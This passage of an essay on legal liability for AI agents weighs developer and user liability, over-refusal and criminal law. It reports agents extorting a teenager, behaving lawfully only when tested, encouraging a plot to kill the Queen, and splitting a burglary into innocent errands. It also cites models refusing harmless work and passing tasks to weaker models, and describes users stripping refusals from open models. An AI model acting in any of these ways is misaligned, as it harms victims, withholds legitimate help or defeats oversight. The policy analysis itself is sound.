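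Developer liability would give companies a stronger reason to disappoint those customers, though only for offences that injure someone who might sue. Liability could also depend on the agent's design. One of the sample rules O'Keefe and colleagues offer makes whoever deploys an agent strictly liable if it is not law-following, and another makes a person liable for knowingly using such an agent. The owner of the invoice firm could avoid this liability by choosing a law-following agent, which is a much clearer reason to pay for one than a small reduction in the risk of an accident. But these rules would not compensate the customer if a law-following agent destroyed the records by mistake.

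Somebody would also have to decide which agents qualify. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably they do so. Pre-deployment requirements may suit developers better than users, because developers are few and can more easily absorb the cost. Tests would have to detect agents that behave lawfully only when they are being tested.

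O'Keefe and colleagues do not think lawsuits are enough when the stakes are high, because illegal acts by agents can be hard to detect and harder to trace to a cause. In one of their scenarios, criminals use an agent to find people who have just made money on cryptocurrency, and the agent threatens a 16-year-old boy until he sends it $90,000. Strict user liability would give him a claim against the criminals, but he could never identify them. If the agent had refused their first instruction, it would not have threatened him.

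### The costs of making developers pay for misuse

A developer that must pay whenever a customer misuses its agent will make the agent refuse some requests it should accept. Models already refuse harmless requests without strict liability. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 55 of 60 trials. DeepSeek R1 refused nothing in the main version of the test, even though some of the prompts were riskier. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code and would not edit them until the testers added a note explaining whose files they were.

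Making a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also turned away more legitimate ones. Fable 5 had a similar problem. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed about 8% of tasks in one set of tests to a weaker model, and that another tester found it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

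Liability would lead agents to refuse more useful tasks where developers cannot charge for the risk. For example, a task might be worth $10 to each honest user, while one request in 100,000 comes from a criminal who will do $400,000 of harm. The expected harm is $4 per request, so society gains about $6 per request by allowing the task. A developer that earns $1 per request and has to pay for the harm would refuse them all. If it could charge $4 more, or ask customers to prove who they are, it could keep serving the honest ones.

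Developers have to monitor customers in order to check them. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic would retain business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models at least as capable, partly to improve how it deals with malicious activity. A liable developer would want to keep more data for longer, which would worry a law firm or a hospital. Strict user liability requires less monitoring and data retention, though victims would still need some way to trace users.

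The most serious objection is that anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing. If developers of hosted models turn criminals away, some will download an open model and run it themselves. An organised gang would do this, though a casual cheat might give up. O'Keefe and colleagues mention technical barriers to running henchmen on large-scale computing infrastructure, but these would do little to stop someone running a small model on a home computer. The user may then be the only person left to sue, so a legislature that made developers liable would still have a reason to keep user liability for these cases.

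One reply to all three objections is to limit developers' liability to misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. Under American product law, manufacturers are already expected to anticipate some misuse. The Ohio bill would protect developers more, since they would not be liable for a user's misuse without negligence or a design defect. Under a foreseeability rule, the developer would pay if its agent obeyed a plain order to break into a customer's system. It would probably not pay if the agent's owner had divided the job into fifty innocent-looking requests, or had deliberately removed the refusals from a downloaded model.

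Limiting liability to foreseeable misuse would reduce over-refusal, because a developer could accept ambiguous requests without being liable for every customer who lied. It would also bring back much of the uncertainty of negligence. Some fraud is always foreseeable, so courts would have to decide how specific the warning signs must be. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine an agent's safety architecture instead of asking whether the agent took care. Developers that had tested their agents' refusals against known tricks would then have evidence in their favour, unlike those that had removed refusals to win customers.

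### Crimes the user did not intend

A user who orders an AI agent to commit a crime cannot use the software's role as a defence. Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through an innocent agent, such as a courier who does not know what is in the parcel. The person who planned the offence is as guilty as if they had committed it personally.

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the owner of the invoice firm did not intend the break-in. Some offences require only recklessness, and the owner might be guilty of one if they learned that the agent had broken into a computer before and then ran it again unchanged. American courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it. That might apply to an owner who strongly suspected what the agent was doing and took steps to avoid finding out, but not to one who was merely incurious.

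Prosecutors also cannot charge the agent. Under English law, Krook explains, a person who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can face trial as if they had committed it, and very little encouragement is enough. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. A human friend who had said the same things would probably have been guilty too.

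Agents can also hire people. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents advertise physical jobs, such as delivering a Pepsi in Barcelona. An agent could divide a burglary into errands so that none of the people it hired knew they were taking part in a crime. If the agent's user had asked for something lawful, there might be nobody to convict.

Krook would fill this gap by making users strictly liable in criminal law for risks that are common knowledge, and by creating an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Of the two proposals for users, the offence of bypassing safeguards seems more useful. It applies to people whose actions have shown their intent, including those who remove the refusals from an open model, and the threat of prison can deter someone who has no money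 to lose.

Strict criminal liability is harder to justify. Legislatures mostly reserve it for minor offences such as selling alcohol to someone underage, where the seller knows exactly which precaution to take. Under it, the owner of the invoice firm could get a criminal record for a break-in that no reasonable check would have prevented. In the forum discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter asked what criminal liability would add if most defendants were companies, which cannot go to prison, and suggested using only civil damages.
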